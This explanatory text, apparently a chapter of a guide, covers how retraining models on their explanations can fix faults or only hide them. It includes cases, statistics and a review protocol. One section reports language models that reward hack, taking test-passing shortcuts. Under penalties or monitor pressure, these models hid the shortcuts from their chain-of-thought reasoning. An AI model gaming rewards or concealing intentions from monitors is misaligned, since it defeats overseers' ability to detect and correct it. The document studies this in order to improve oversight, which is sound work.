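### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Diagnosed problem | Remedy to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature that is easy to find and alter | Altered copies of the training cases | Realistic changes, made to cases of every class |
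| Spurious link with some exceptions in the data | Reweighting, or retraining the last layer | A record of which cases are exceptions, and enough of them |
| Wrong labels | Relabelling | Someone who knows the right answers |
| Missing or impossible values | Correcting the training data | An expert in the field, and a test set nobody has used to choose the changes |
| Spurious feature that people can mark but not alter | Explanation penalty | Accurate marking, a good alternative feature, and external data to set λ |
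| Accepted feature with an effect in the wrong direction | Monotonic constraint | A direction that holds for everyone, and constraints on any proxies |
| Fault that appears in only some training runs | Several seeds, keeping a model that passes a direct test | An accurate test and the cost of extra runs |
| Language model relying on a recognisable internal feature | Suppressing it, then fine-tuning | A good autoencoder and a model that already knows the legitimate signal |
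| Spurious feature and answer that always coincide, with no other source of knowledge | Collecting new data | Cases where the two come apart |

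## What can go wrong when a model is tuned until its explanations look reasonable?

An explanation summarises a model, and many different models share the same summary. A team that keeps retraining a model until its explanations look right may therefore end up with a model that has the same fault but better-looking explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) warn in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that companies could deliberately exploit this ambiguity to mislead outsiders, but a team that sincerely wants to fix a fault can also mislead itself.

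### Many models share one explanation

In the earlier example with the hospital tag, a model estimated the severity of a disease from a lung measurement and the shade of the tag, which equalled the severity exactly in the training data. Suppose the scanner also prints the same shade along the margin of the image, and nobody on the team has noticed. The team marks the tag as irrelevant and adds an explanation penalty with weight λ. These are three of the models that training could produce:

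| Model relies on | Error on similar data | Penalty | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Tag | 0 | λ | 2.00 |
| Margin | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Training minimises the error plus the penalty, so it produces the margin model for any λ above zero. The attribution for the tag would be zero, which would be accurate. The team would see a model that ignores the tag and predicts perfectly on held-out data, but the model would do as badly at the new hospital as before.

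A model loses accuracy on the collected data if it gives up the tag's information, but not if it gets that information from somewhere the explanation doesn't cover. If both options are available, the training objective favours the second.

Many different models could produce the same reasonable-looking explanations. If each heat map is a 7 × 7 grid, 50 of them contain 2,450 numbers, far fewer than the number of weights in a common image model. This count doesn't prove that two models with the same heat maps will behave differently on other images, because many changes to the weights have no effect on a model's behavior.

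Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, altered a text model so that it gave the same predictions on ordinary film reviews, and typically the same explanations, but behaved differently when words were missing. Nobody who read only whole reviews and their explanations could have told the two models apart. One common score for explanations measures how far the model's confidence drops when someone deletes the highlighted words. For explanations based on attention, which measures how strongly the model draws on each word, the alteration raised this score from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the altered model, compared with 0.38 for the explanation method LIME with the original. The researchers engineered this difference, and ordinary training wouldn't necessarily produce it.

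### Reliance moves to something the explanation doesn't show

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, used census records to train a model to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When they retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex, a legally protected feature, the importance of sex fell to zero. However, more than 98% of predictions on the test data stayed the same, and the gap between men's and women's average predicted chance of a high income fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

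The explanation correctly showed that the model no longer used sex. Instead, the model relied more on marital status and on the person's role in the household (such as "husband" or "wife"). These fields served as proxies for sex, as other fields can when a team deletes a feature.

Begley and colleagues also corrected the model by training it to reduce the gap itself. Sex still influenced this version's predictions, and together with the household field it almost exactly offset the effect of marital status and the other features. A reviewer who wanted equal average predictions for men and women would have picked the wrong model by checking whether sex appeared in the explanation. If the law forbids any use of sex, though, the version trained to reduce the gap isn't acceptable either, and the team has to reduce the gap another way.

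Begley and colleagues suggest explaining the gap as well as the predictions. They divide it among the features so that

sum of the features' scores = average prediction for one group − average prediction for the other

Retraining can still move the blame from sex to marital status, but the total can't fall unless the gap does.

A model's reliance on unwanted inputs can also move to a part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and penalised it when the attention in its last layer fell on words that people hadn't considered relevant. They then used attribution methods that had played no part in training to compare the words the model relied on with the words people considered relevant.

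The table gives the percentage chance that a randomly chosen relevant word scores higher than a randomly chosen other word, so guessing would give 50. Attention rollout combines attention from all the layers, and ALTI and DecompX also account for the whole model.

| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Penalty on last-layer attention | Strict limit on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
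| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

The penalty on last-layer attention greatly improved that explanation and barely affected the others. When Ferreira and colleagues examined the model layer by layer, they found that only the top layer's attributions had become more plausible. They conclude that the model still used the other words in its lower layers, where the penalty didn't apply. It could do this because each layer mixes information between words. By the last layer, the position of "wonderful" can carry information from anywhere in the review, so attention to that position doesn't mean the model relies on the word "wonderful".

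The last column shows a stricter method, in which Ferreira and colleagues required the mismatch between attention rollout and the relevant words to stay below a fixed limit. The scores from all the attribution methods then changed together, which suggests that the model really did rely more on those words. It also became less accurate, both on similar reviews and on reviews from four other sources. A penalty applied only to the last layer leads instead to a better explanation with no loss of accuracy, but without a real change in the model.

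### Repeated retraining selects a lucky run

A team can also get better explanations by training several models and keeping the one whose explanations look best. Suppose it trains 20 equally accurate models with different seeds and has reviewers score how plausible each one's explanations are. Some of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the models, and the rest is noise, for instance from which cases the reviewers saw or from random sampling in the explanation method. Suppose real differences and noise each account for half the variance, the average score is 60 and the standard deviation is 10.

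If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 78.7. The best estimate of its real plausibility is

60 + 0.5 × (78.7 − 60) ≈ 69.3

where 0.5 is the share of the variance that is real. About half of the winner's apparent lead is therefore noise, and if reviewers scored it again on fresh cases, they should expect a score of about 69. If the noise comes entirely from the choice of cases, scoring every model on four times as many would raise the real share of the variance from 50% to 80%.

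The half of the winner's lead that is real is a lead only in plausibility. If real plausibility has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy at a new hospital, choosing the winner improves that accuracy by 0.4 standard deviations on average. If the team could reliably measure accuracy there and choose by that, the average gain would be 1.87 standard deviations.

Ferreira and colleagues found little evidence that plausibility is a good basis for choosing between models. They trained each kind of model with 15 seeds, and a model's reliance on plausible words did not reliably predict its performance on reviews from other sources. They found no systematic way to pick the models that would do best on those reviews using the information available during model selection.

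A team that retrains until reviewers are satisfied is also selecting among runs, just one at a time. Suppose that a flawed model has a 15% chance of looking acceptable in any one review, and that retraining changes the explanations but not the flaw. If the team tries up to eight times, the chance that some version passes is

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 73%

Someone who sees only the version that passed would think the review was fairly strict. The number of failed attempts matters for the same reason that insurance regulators ask which variables a company tried and rejected.

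Teams can also choose among explanations of a single model. Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant from an Australian credit dataset whom a model refused a loan. They used ten algorithms that look for changes to the application that would reverse the decision. One found nothing, and the other nine gave widely varying answers. For example, one of the nine changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, while another changed only their other investments. A developer could get an explanation that included any given feature by switching algorithms. Practitioners have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, so a developer who prefers the one that makes the most sense will probably end up with plausible explanations whatever the model is like.

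### Reviewers stop looking once they see what they expected

People tend to examine evidence less critically when it agrees with what they already think, a habit known as confirmation bias. When reviewers see an odd explanation, they question the data, run tests and perhaps retrain the model, but when an explanation looks sensible, they usually stop there. Over several rounds, the faults that remain tend to be those that produce sensible-looking explanations, even though each decision seems reasonable on its own.

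Suppose a company's models have 120 faults. Eighty produce odd explanations, and 40 produce explanations that look fine. In each round, the reviewers investigate only the odd explanations and fix half of the faults behind them.

| | Faults that look odd | Faults that look fine | Share that look fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 40 | 33% |
| After one round | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 20 | 40 | 67% |
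| After three rounds | 10 | 40 | 80% |

The company has fixed 70 faults, which is an achievement. But its reviewers now see very little that looks wrong, and they would never investigate most of the faults that remain. They could find some of these by running their follow-up tests on a few randomly chosen models whose explanations look fine.

The evidence that reviewers behave this way is indirect. It comes mainly from the experiments on belief bias and on data scientists who explained away odd plots, and nobody in those experiments was repairing a model over several rounds. The bias may well be stronger in a team that has just spent weeks on a repair, because they have more reason to want the next explanation to look right.

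More careful reviewers would still miss faults that none of the available cases trigger. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a team that gets a trained image model from another company. In the original training data, pictures of horses had a copyright tag in the bottom left corner, and the model learned to use the tag. The team has only a small set of pictures, none of them with tags. On these, the model is accurate and its heat maps highlight the horse. The team approves the model, but once in use it labels a picture of a cat with a copyright tag as a horse.

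Each explanation the reviewers saw could be faithful, since the model did recognise those horses by their bodies. The mistake was to treat approval of those explanations as approval of everything else the model had learned. This mistake is increasingly relevant because many teams now adapt large models that other organisations trained, and have no access to the training data.

Linhardt and colleagues propose weakening whatever the approved cases didn't exercise. A neural network passes information between units, each of which responds to some pattern in the input. Their method multiplies each unit's output a by

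c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

where E[a²] is the average of its squared output on the approved cases and λ controls how strong the pruning is. Suppose that λ is 0.1, and that this average is 4 for a unit that responds to horses and 0.01 for one that responds to copyright tags. The horse unit keeps 98% of its output and the tag unit only 9%. In practice a single unit often responds to several patterns, so a second version of the method applies the same formula to combinations of units.

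The researchers tested this by adding the spurious feature to either none or all of the test cases, whatever their class. The pruned models relied much less on it and were more accurate on new data. Nobody had to identify the tag first, which is a big advantage over an explanation penalty. However, the method can't tell a spurious pattern from a valid one that is missing from the approved cases. If all the approved pictures show horses standing up, pruning may weaken the model's ability to recognise one lying down.

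### An explanation stops giving warnings once a team trains on it

Explanations are useful in a review partly because nobody has optimised them. A heat map that highlights the lungs is some evidence that the model uses the lungs, but it is much weaker evidence if the model was trained to produce such maps. Hsia and colleagues describe this kind of problem using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

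Suppose that after a repair, a team thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault remains. A sound model passes review 90% of the time. If the explanations played no part in the repair, a flawed model passes 20% of the time, so the chance that a model is flawed after passing is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

If the repair trained the model to produce explanations that look right, a flawed model might pass the review 80% of the time. Replacing 0.2 with 0.8 in the calculation then gives 47%, so passing the review is almost no evidence of whether the model is still flawed.

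The penalty can also hide faults that nobody had in mind when they chose it. Suppose a team's model relied on hospital tags, so the team penalises heat maps that highlight areas outside the lungs. If the model has also learned to use pen marks on patients' skin, the original heat maps might have revealed this, but the retrained model's heat maps may not.

### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

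The clearest recent example comes from a language model that writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers read this reasoning to find out whether a model earned a reward in training by doing the task or by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

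Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Characteristics of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. Anyone who judged the run by how often the reasoning mentioned shortcuts would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was apparently getting worse.

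If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. This is a rough estimate, because some solutions with those characteristics may not have been shortcuts. The reasoning still had some use, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned rewards.

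Software calculates an attribution from the model by a fixed formula, so the attribution can't change unless something in the model's calculations changes. Written reasoning, however, is part of the model's output, and training can change its wording as directly as it can change an answer. A model can learn to stop writing "I'll just make the tests pass" while still writing the same code.

The difference is one of degree, however. The model's calculations changed in the film review experiment too, but only in the last layer, where the change had little effect on which words the model used. Written reasoning can also affect the answer, because what the model has already written influences what it writes next. If a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, some of those steps may have to appear in the text. A comment on whether a step is legitimate doesn't, so a penalty can remove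 it more easily.

Reasoning can become misleading even if nobody penalises it directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes openly available models that learned to take shortcuts during training. When the researchers added a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, the models still took the shortcuts but wrote reasoning about solving the problem properly. One possible reason is that honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written, so it was penalised less. A team that keeps explanations out of the training objective should still check whether other settings have affected them.

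### The case for training on explanations

Training on explanations can still work. Penalising a network for relying on grey squares worked, and so did suppressing a language model's internal features for gender. In both cases the researchers knew what the model should ignore, and they measured success by its predictions on data where the spurious link was absent.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, report similar success with fairness. They matched similar people from two groups, such as men and women, and compared the attributions for their predictions. If salary counted heavily for men but not for similar women, they treated salary as a source of unfairness. They then tried two ways of using the features they found to correct the models, on one artificial dataset and eight real ones. Both made the attributions more alike and reduced the differences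 in outcomes, with a small loss in performance. The result is convincing because they measured outcomes separately, since Begley and colleagues found that a gap in outcomes can remain after attributions change.

Even the film review experiment provides some support. Penalising last-layer attention improved average performance on reviews from all four outside sources. The average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on a collection of film reviews and by less than one point on the other three. Ferreira and colleagues found that the improvement came largely from fewer runs doing very badly.

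A team that measured only accuracy on outside data would have been right to adopt the penalty but wrong to think it worked by making the model rely more on the relevant words, because that reliance hardly increased. This mistake could matter later, for example if the team cited the improvement as proof that its model now reads reviews the way people do. When the researchers did force the model to rely on those words, it became less accurate, perhaps because a model also needs words that people don't consider relevant.

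Since 2025, people who build and study language models have been debating whether to train on written reasoning at all. OpenAI's March 2025 paper, *CoT Monitoring*, provides evidence for both sides. It used one language model to read the reasoning of another that was writing code, and found that this could reveal cheating far more effectively than looking only at the model's actions and outputs. It then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. Light training pressure produced models that were more capable and better behaved, but under too much pressure the models learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

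Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why. Anthropic has also trained on reasoning by accident, more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a 2026 critique, argues that this makes it harder to know how well behaved the company's current models are. Evaluators might miss misbehaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional because the reasoning looked innocent. If developers use the reasoning of these models to start training later ones, the problem could carry over. The critique acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report doesn't depend much on reading the models' reasoning, which limits the damage to the company's safety case.

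The strongest argument for training on explanations is that they can provide feedback where behaviour alone can't. If two models write the same working code, only their reasoning may show that one of them was looking for a way to cheat. But losing the explanation as a warning also does the most harm in these cases, because there may be no other way to notice the problem. A team that trains an X-ray model on its heat maps can still use another hospital's patients to test whether the model improved. It loses one of several checks, which may be worth it if the penalty is aimed at the right feature. A developer who can see a language model's intentions only in its reasoning risks much more, even if light pressure on the reasoning would improve the model for a while.

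## How can a team tell whether retraining improved the model or only its explanations?

After retraining, a team needs evidence that the retraining didn't shape. It is easiest to get if the team decides what would count as a fault, and what would count as a repair, before it looks at any explanations. Suppose a team suspects that its model finds collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains. It could follow this procedure, shown with invented entries:

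| Step | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down expectations before seeing explanations | The edge of the lung should matter. Drains and image borders shouldn't. | Reviewers finding a reason to accept whatever they see |
| 2. State the suspected fault as a testable prediction | Erasing the drain lowers the predicted probability more than erasing an equal area elsewhere. | A suspicion so vague that no result could count against it |
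| 3. Fix the success measure | At a second hospital, the model finds at least 5 percentage points more of the collapsed lungs in patients without drains, with no more false alarms. | Picking whichever measure happened to improve |
| 4. Limit the number of rounds | Three | Retraining until some version passes by luck |
| 5. Retrain with several seeds | Five runs with the repair and five without | Mistaking a lucky run for a repair |
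| 6. Judge the result on unused data and explanation methods | The second hospital's images, opened once, and an attribution method that played no part in training | Rewarding the model for fitting the check itself |

### Before anyone opens the explanations

Physicists often settle how they will analyse an experiment before they see its result, so that the result can't influence the analysis. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) recommend that a team likewise decide in advance which explanations would make it reject the model, investigate further or accept it. The plan should cover unsurprising explanations too, because an attribution that highlights the expected features shows only that the model fits prior expectations, which may be wrong. Gambhir et al. question whether the team needs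 an explanation if none would change what it does.

The order matters because seeing an explanation can make people more trusting. In the experiments in *HIVE* (2021), participants who saw explanations of an image model's predictions tended to believe the predictions even when they were wrong. They were somewhat more confident in the correct ones, so the explanations had some use.

The choice of success measure can matter as much as the model. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) describe an attempt to predict how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares is right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many, while one that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Anyone who tried both could report only the first result.

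Hofman and colleagues propose that developers register their plans twice. Before training, they write down the question, the outcome, the features, how they will divide the data, the measure of success and the models they will compare against. They register again before opening the test data. Hofman and colleagues tried this with machine learning researchers and concluded that several might have produced biased estimates without the protocol.

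If a team measures how well reviewers can predict the model's answers, retraining the model to match people's expectations could raise the score even if nobody understands the model any better. González and colleagues point out that a model's answers are easier to predict when the model agrees with those expectations.

The measure also needs enough cases. If the second hospital has 50 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, a gain of 5 percentage points is two or three patients, compared with 25 if it has 500.

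### Comparing the runs

Suppose the team trains five models without the repair and five with it, using the same five seeds. This is the share of collapsed lungs that each model finds in patients without drains:

| Seed | Without repair | With repair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 66% | +8 |
| 2 | 63% | 62% | −1 |
| 3 | 60% | 71% | +11 |
| 4 | 55% | 60% | +5 |
| 5 | 64% | 73% | +9 |

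The average gain is 6.4 points, which meets the target. A team that trained only one model each way could have seen anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 11. The standard error of the average is about 2.1 points, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The team still has to test the model it intends to use.

The team should open the reserved data only once, after choosing a model. If the result disappoints and the team adjusts the model and tests it again on the same data, the new score is no longer an unbiased estimate. Hofman and colleagues give this warning about a developer who responds to a poor test score by adding regularisation. That adjustment is sensible and may well help, but the team needs fresh data to find out.

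Other explanation methods can reveal a superficial change. In the film review model, for example, they showed that last-layer attention had improved while other attributions had hardly changed. But these methods can't show that the model is sound. A model that has stopped relying on the drain and now relies on the stitches holding it in place might look better under every method, and only testing it on patients without drains would reveal the problem.

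Explanation scores need their own baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scanning methods found apparent responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people. The paper recommends running the complete analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism in question, such as ones with random weights. If a trained model's explanations were no better than those of random networks, the model would have a one in 21 chance, just under 5%, of outscoring all of 20 randomised networks. Beating random networks is an easy test, but a plausibility score that fails it is no evidence that retraining repaired the model.

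### XAI-Refine, a worked example

In *XAI-REFINE*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated much of such a procedure for a model that estimates age from brain scans. Each scan records how closely activity in every pair of 81 brain regions rises and falls together. The data are 1,297 scans of 613 people from a study at Emory University, and each person's scans appear in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

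Their system, XAI-Refine, works in a loop:

1. Train the model with five seeds and explain each version. Keep a finding only if it recurs across seeds and passes a check on the model's actual behaviour, such as a perturbation test.
2. Turn each finding into a question for the scientific literature, search for studies and check that they apply.
3. Work out which values of the explanation the evidence allows.
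4. If the model's value lies outside that range, find the nearest value inside it.
5. Retrain the model with a penalty for missing the new value.
6. Accept the new model or return to the old one, then explain the result and start again.

The questions leave out the model's answer. In one illustration, the model's age estimate rises with the strength of a connection pattern involving the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with a measured slope of +0.12 among people aged 60 to 80. The question asks how that pattern changes with age in a comparable population, without mentioning the positive slope, because a search for studies showing an increase would probably find some even if most studies showed otherwise.

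The literature doesn't supply the new value directly. It determines a set of acceptable values C, and the system chooses the one closest to the model's current value:

new value = the r in C that minimises the distance between r and the current value

If the evidence indicates that the slope shouldn't be positive, C contains zero and everything below it, so the new value is min(0.12, 0) = 0. The system doesn't copy a slope of, say, −0.3 from a published study. This smallest-change rule makes sense because published effect sizes often come from different scanners and populations, and a small change does less damage if the literature is wrong. If the system finds no applicable evidence, every value is acceptable, so it leaves the model unchanged.

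Sometimes the evidence is too weak to establish the direction of an effect. The model gave little weight to connections involving the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, two neighbouring regions near the back of the brain. Studies linked these connections to ageing but didn't reliably show whether they strengthen or weaken with age. The system therefore increased their importance in the model without constraining the direction of their effect.

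Before a full retraining, the system tries each penalty briefly and compares the result with a sham, in which it continues training the same model for the same time without the penalty. This separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of extra training. It then accepts a retrained model only if it meets three conditions on the validation data:

- prediction error has not risen by more than a set amount
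- the targeted explanations have moved towards their new values by at least a set amount
- other aspects of the model's behaviour have not changed by more than a set amount.

The explanations also have to change in the same way across seeds. These conditions would stop a team from accepting a model merely because its explanations look better, but they don't guarantee better predictions, since the first condition allows a small loss of accuracy.

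Qiao and colleagues kept the model from the sixth round because three more rounds brought no improvement on the validation data. They didn't use the test data to choose it.

### How many explanations held up?

To measure reliability, Qiao and colleagues recorded claims such as "this connection raises the predicted age" and checked them on people and models not used to produce them. A claim counted as confirmed in a new model if the connection was still among the 5% most influential and pushed predictions in the same direction. A random claim would pass about 2.5% of the time.

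| How they produced the claims | Number of claims | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 33 | 10.9% |
| Agreement across several runs | 32 | 45.0% |
| Full protocol, with a check that changing the connection changes the prediction as claimed | 29 | 65.0% |

A reviewer who explains one model and generalizes to similar models would be wrong most of the time here. The claims may be accurate for that model, but they are a poor basis for deciding how to retrain because the next run may rely on different connections.

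The rise from 45.0% to 65.0% in the last step of the table is puzzling because the full protocol removed only three of the 32 claims. If 45% of the 32 held up, that is about 14 claims, and removing three that didn't would raise the rate only to about 50%. The 65.0% must therefore come from a different set of models or claims, or contain a mistake. The earlier jump from 10.9% to 45.0%, which came from requiring several runs to agree, doesn't have this problem.

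### Did the literature make the model better?

The average error fell from 4.54 years to 4.38, an improvement of about eight weeks. Guessing the average age for everyone in the test set would give an error of about 5 years if ages follow a bell curve. Qiao and colleagues also trained models with the same kinds of constraint but with randomly chosen targets or the intended directions reversed. They checked nine targets in each of five runs, for 45 checks per method.

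| Training | Average error | Targets that moved as XAI-Refine intended |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.54 years | – |
| Random targets | 4.46 years | 24 of 45 |
| Reversed directions | 4.62 years | 23 of 45 |
| XAI-Refine | 4.38 years | 38 of 45 |

The last column is good evidence that the constraints changed what they were meant to change. With random targets, the result was about what a coin toss would give. But the changes were small, and by another of the paper's measures, each round closed on average less than 2% of the remaining distance to the ideal values.

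The evidence that knowledge of the brain improved the predictions is weaker. Random targets produced about half of the gain, so some of it may come from the restraint that any extra penalty puts on training. The other half is about four weeks of age. If we treat the runs as independent, XAI-Refine and random targets differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The difference between random targets and the original model is even less certain. The overall gain of about three standard errors is more convincing, but five runs are too few to say how much the penalty and the knowledge of the brain each contributed. Comparing the runs seed by seed might give a clearer answer.

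Some of the nine targets are also general statistical goals that have little to do with the brain. One is to reduce the average bias within each age group, and another is to stop predictions from bunching around the middle of the age range. Another useful control would keep those targets and drop the ones that depend on the neuroscience literature.

Hiding the model's answer from the search seems to have helped. When the researchers included the answer in the search's input, the error rose to 4.68 years, the worst result among seven versions that each lacked one part of the system. That version's results varied a lot from run to run, so its exact rank isn't reliable.

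One reviewer checked 37 of the literature records, reading the evidence before seeing the model's claim or the proposed change. The reviewer accepted 32 of the changes. The other five all went beyond the evidence, for instance by turning an average trend across a group into a rule for every individual. Because there was only one reviewer, we can't tell how often another expert would have disagreed. The records also weren't a random sample, so the acceptance rate may not apply to the rest.

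All the scans come from one cohort, and the test set contains 92 people. More seeds would reduce the uncertainty from training but not from testing on so few people. Testing on scans from another hospital would be more informative than another five runs.

### Random targets have exposed this problem before

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested HINT and SCR, two methods that train a model to base its answers to questions about pictures on the parts people consider relevant. Models that answer such questions often guess from the question alone, for example by answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of a banana. The test data had a different mix of answers from the training data, so guessing worked badly.

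| Regions the model learned to use | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training helped by weakening the models' learned preference for common answers, rather than by teaching them to use the relevant regions, as the first two rows alone would suggest. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to around 75%. A simple penalty that pushed the score of every answer towards zero worked about as well, at 48.9%. On a dataset where the mix of answers didn't change, guidance towards the relevant regions reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

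Training with the relevant regions had some effect on where the models looked, but even afterward, less than a third of correct answers relied mainly on a relevant region.

Guidance from people may still help. *VisFIS* (2022) reports a later method that doesn't improve performance when the guidance is random, so its gains are harder to explain as a side effect of training. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that the usual tests often gave the model image information that didn't contain the relevant object, so the model couldn't have learned to use it. When they corrected this, the methods could be much more effective. A team whose repair does no better than random targets should check that the model's input contained the relevant information before giving up on the repair.

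### Do the explanations improve the decision?

A repair can improve the model even if the explanations contributed nothing to it, because the team might have made the same change after looking at the data and the model's mistakes. Guo and colleagues show how to test this by treating debugging as a decision. The developer chooses a new version of the model, which is judged by its accuracy on new data. The test measures how much the expected accuracy rises when the developer sees explanations as well as the data and predictions.

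A team can separate three quantities. The *theoretic value* is the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from the information about individual cases, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is. The *human-complementary value* is what remains to be gained beyond the information people already use. The *behavioural value* is the actual difference in results between people who get explanations and people who don't. If either of the first two is close to zero, there is little point in running an experiment to measure the third.

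An ideal reasoner who has the data and predictions gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. But a team reviewing a model is trying to learn about the model, and LIME can reveal more about it by running it on altered images that aren't in the data. The team could also test the model on altered images without LIME, so it should compare the explanations with other tests that take the same effort.

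In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 models, 300 of them flawed. Keeping a flawed model causes a loss of 2 units and needlessly changing a sound one causes a loss of 1, so the company should change a model if the chance of a flaw is above a third. An external test flags 70% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. Explanations look odd for 60% of flawed models and 30% of sound ones, independently of the test.

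| What the team uses | Flawed models kept | Sound models changed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, and keeps every model | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| Explanations only | 120 | 210 | 450 |
| External test only | 90 | 140 | 320 |
| Both, in the best possible way | 90 | 140 | 320 |
| Both, changing a model if either looks bad | 36 | 308 | 380 |

The explanations save 150 units for a team with no external test and nothing for a team that has one, because they don't change what the second team should do. If the test passes a model but its explanations look odd, the chance of a flaw rises from 14% to 24%, which is still below a third, so the team should keep the model. If the test flags a model but its explanations look fine, the chance falls from 60% to 46%, which is still above a third, so the team should change it. A team that retrains whenever an explanation looks odd does worse than one that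 never sees the explanations.

If keeping a flawed model were five times as bad as changing a sound one, the best policy would instead be to change a model when either check looks bad. This would reduce the weighted total of mistakes from 590 with the test alone to 488. The value of the explanations therefore depends on their quality, the decision, and what else the team knows.

Measuring the behavioural value requires a comparison group, preferably one that sees fake explanations. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced a model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. In two other experiments, where people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and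 +1 points.

In their test closest to a model review, a language model stood in for the human reviewer and had to identify which of two other language models had been trained on toxic comments. Giving it descriptions of the five most important internal features improved accuracy by 4 points, while giving it one or two descriptions made no difference. The result may not hold for human reviewers. A company that reviews many models could run its own version by planting faults in some of them and giving explanations to a random half of its reviewers.

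### What the review record should contain

Someone who wasn't involved should be able to tell from the record what the team expected, what it tried and why it accepted the result. The record should include:

- the expectations and how confident the experts were in them, dated before anyone saw an explanation
- the suspected fault, the result that would have counted against it, and what the test found
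- the success measure, the required improvement and any limit on losses for particular groups
- which data the team used for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test, and how often it opened the last of these
- every version it trained, with its seed, including the ones it rejected
- which explanation methods influenced training and which it kept back
- the results for the sham and random-target controls, with the variation between runs
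- who reviewed the explanations, and whether they knew which model was the repaired one
- what the team still doesn't know, including explanations it couldn't check against any evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a report should state the scope of its claim. Accuracy figures alone can support "The model finds more collapsed lungs in patients without drains at this hospital," because that claim is about predictions. "The model no longer uses drains" is about how the model works, so it needs a direct test.

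### When to undo a change

The team should return to the previous version if the new one misses the success measure on the reserved data, however much its explanations have improved, or if the direct test shows that its predictions depend on the suspected feature as much as before. A higher overall score doesn't compensate for that continued dependence, because the gain may come from patients for whom the fault doesn't matter.

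Harm to a particular group is another reason, if it exceeds the limit the team set beforehand. A large change in behaviour that the repair wasn't supposed to affect is also a reason. Retraining always changes a model somewhat, so the team needs to know how much change is normal. Qiao and colleagues measured how far ordinary retrained models differ from one another and counted a change as drift only if it was larger than 95% of those differences.

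If random targets work as well as the ones experts chose, the retrained model may still be better than the old one, but the team can't credit the experts' knowledge for the improvement. It should consider a simpler penalty that needs no expert input. If explanations have improved only under the method used in training, the team should stop citing those explanations as evidence. It should also remove the penalty unless predictions on the reserved data have improved enough to justify keeping it.

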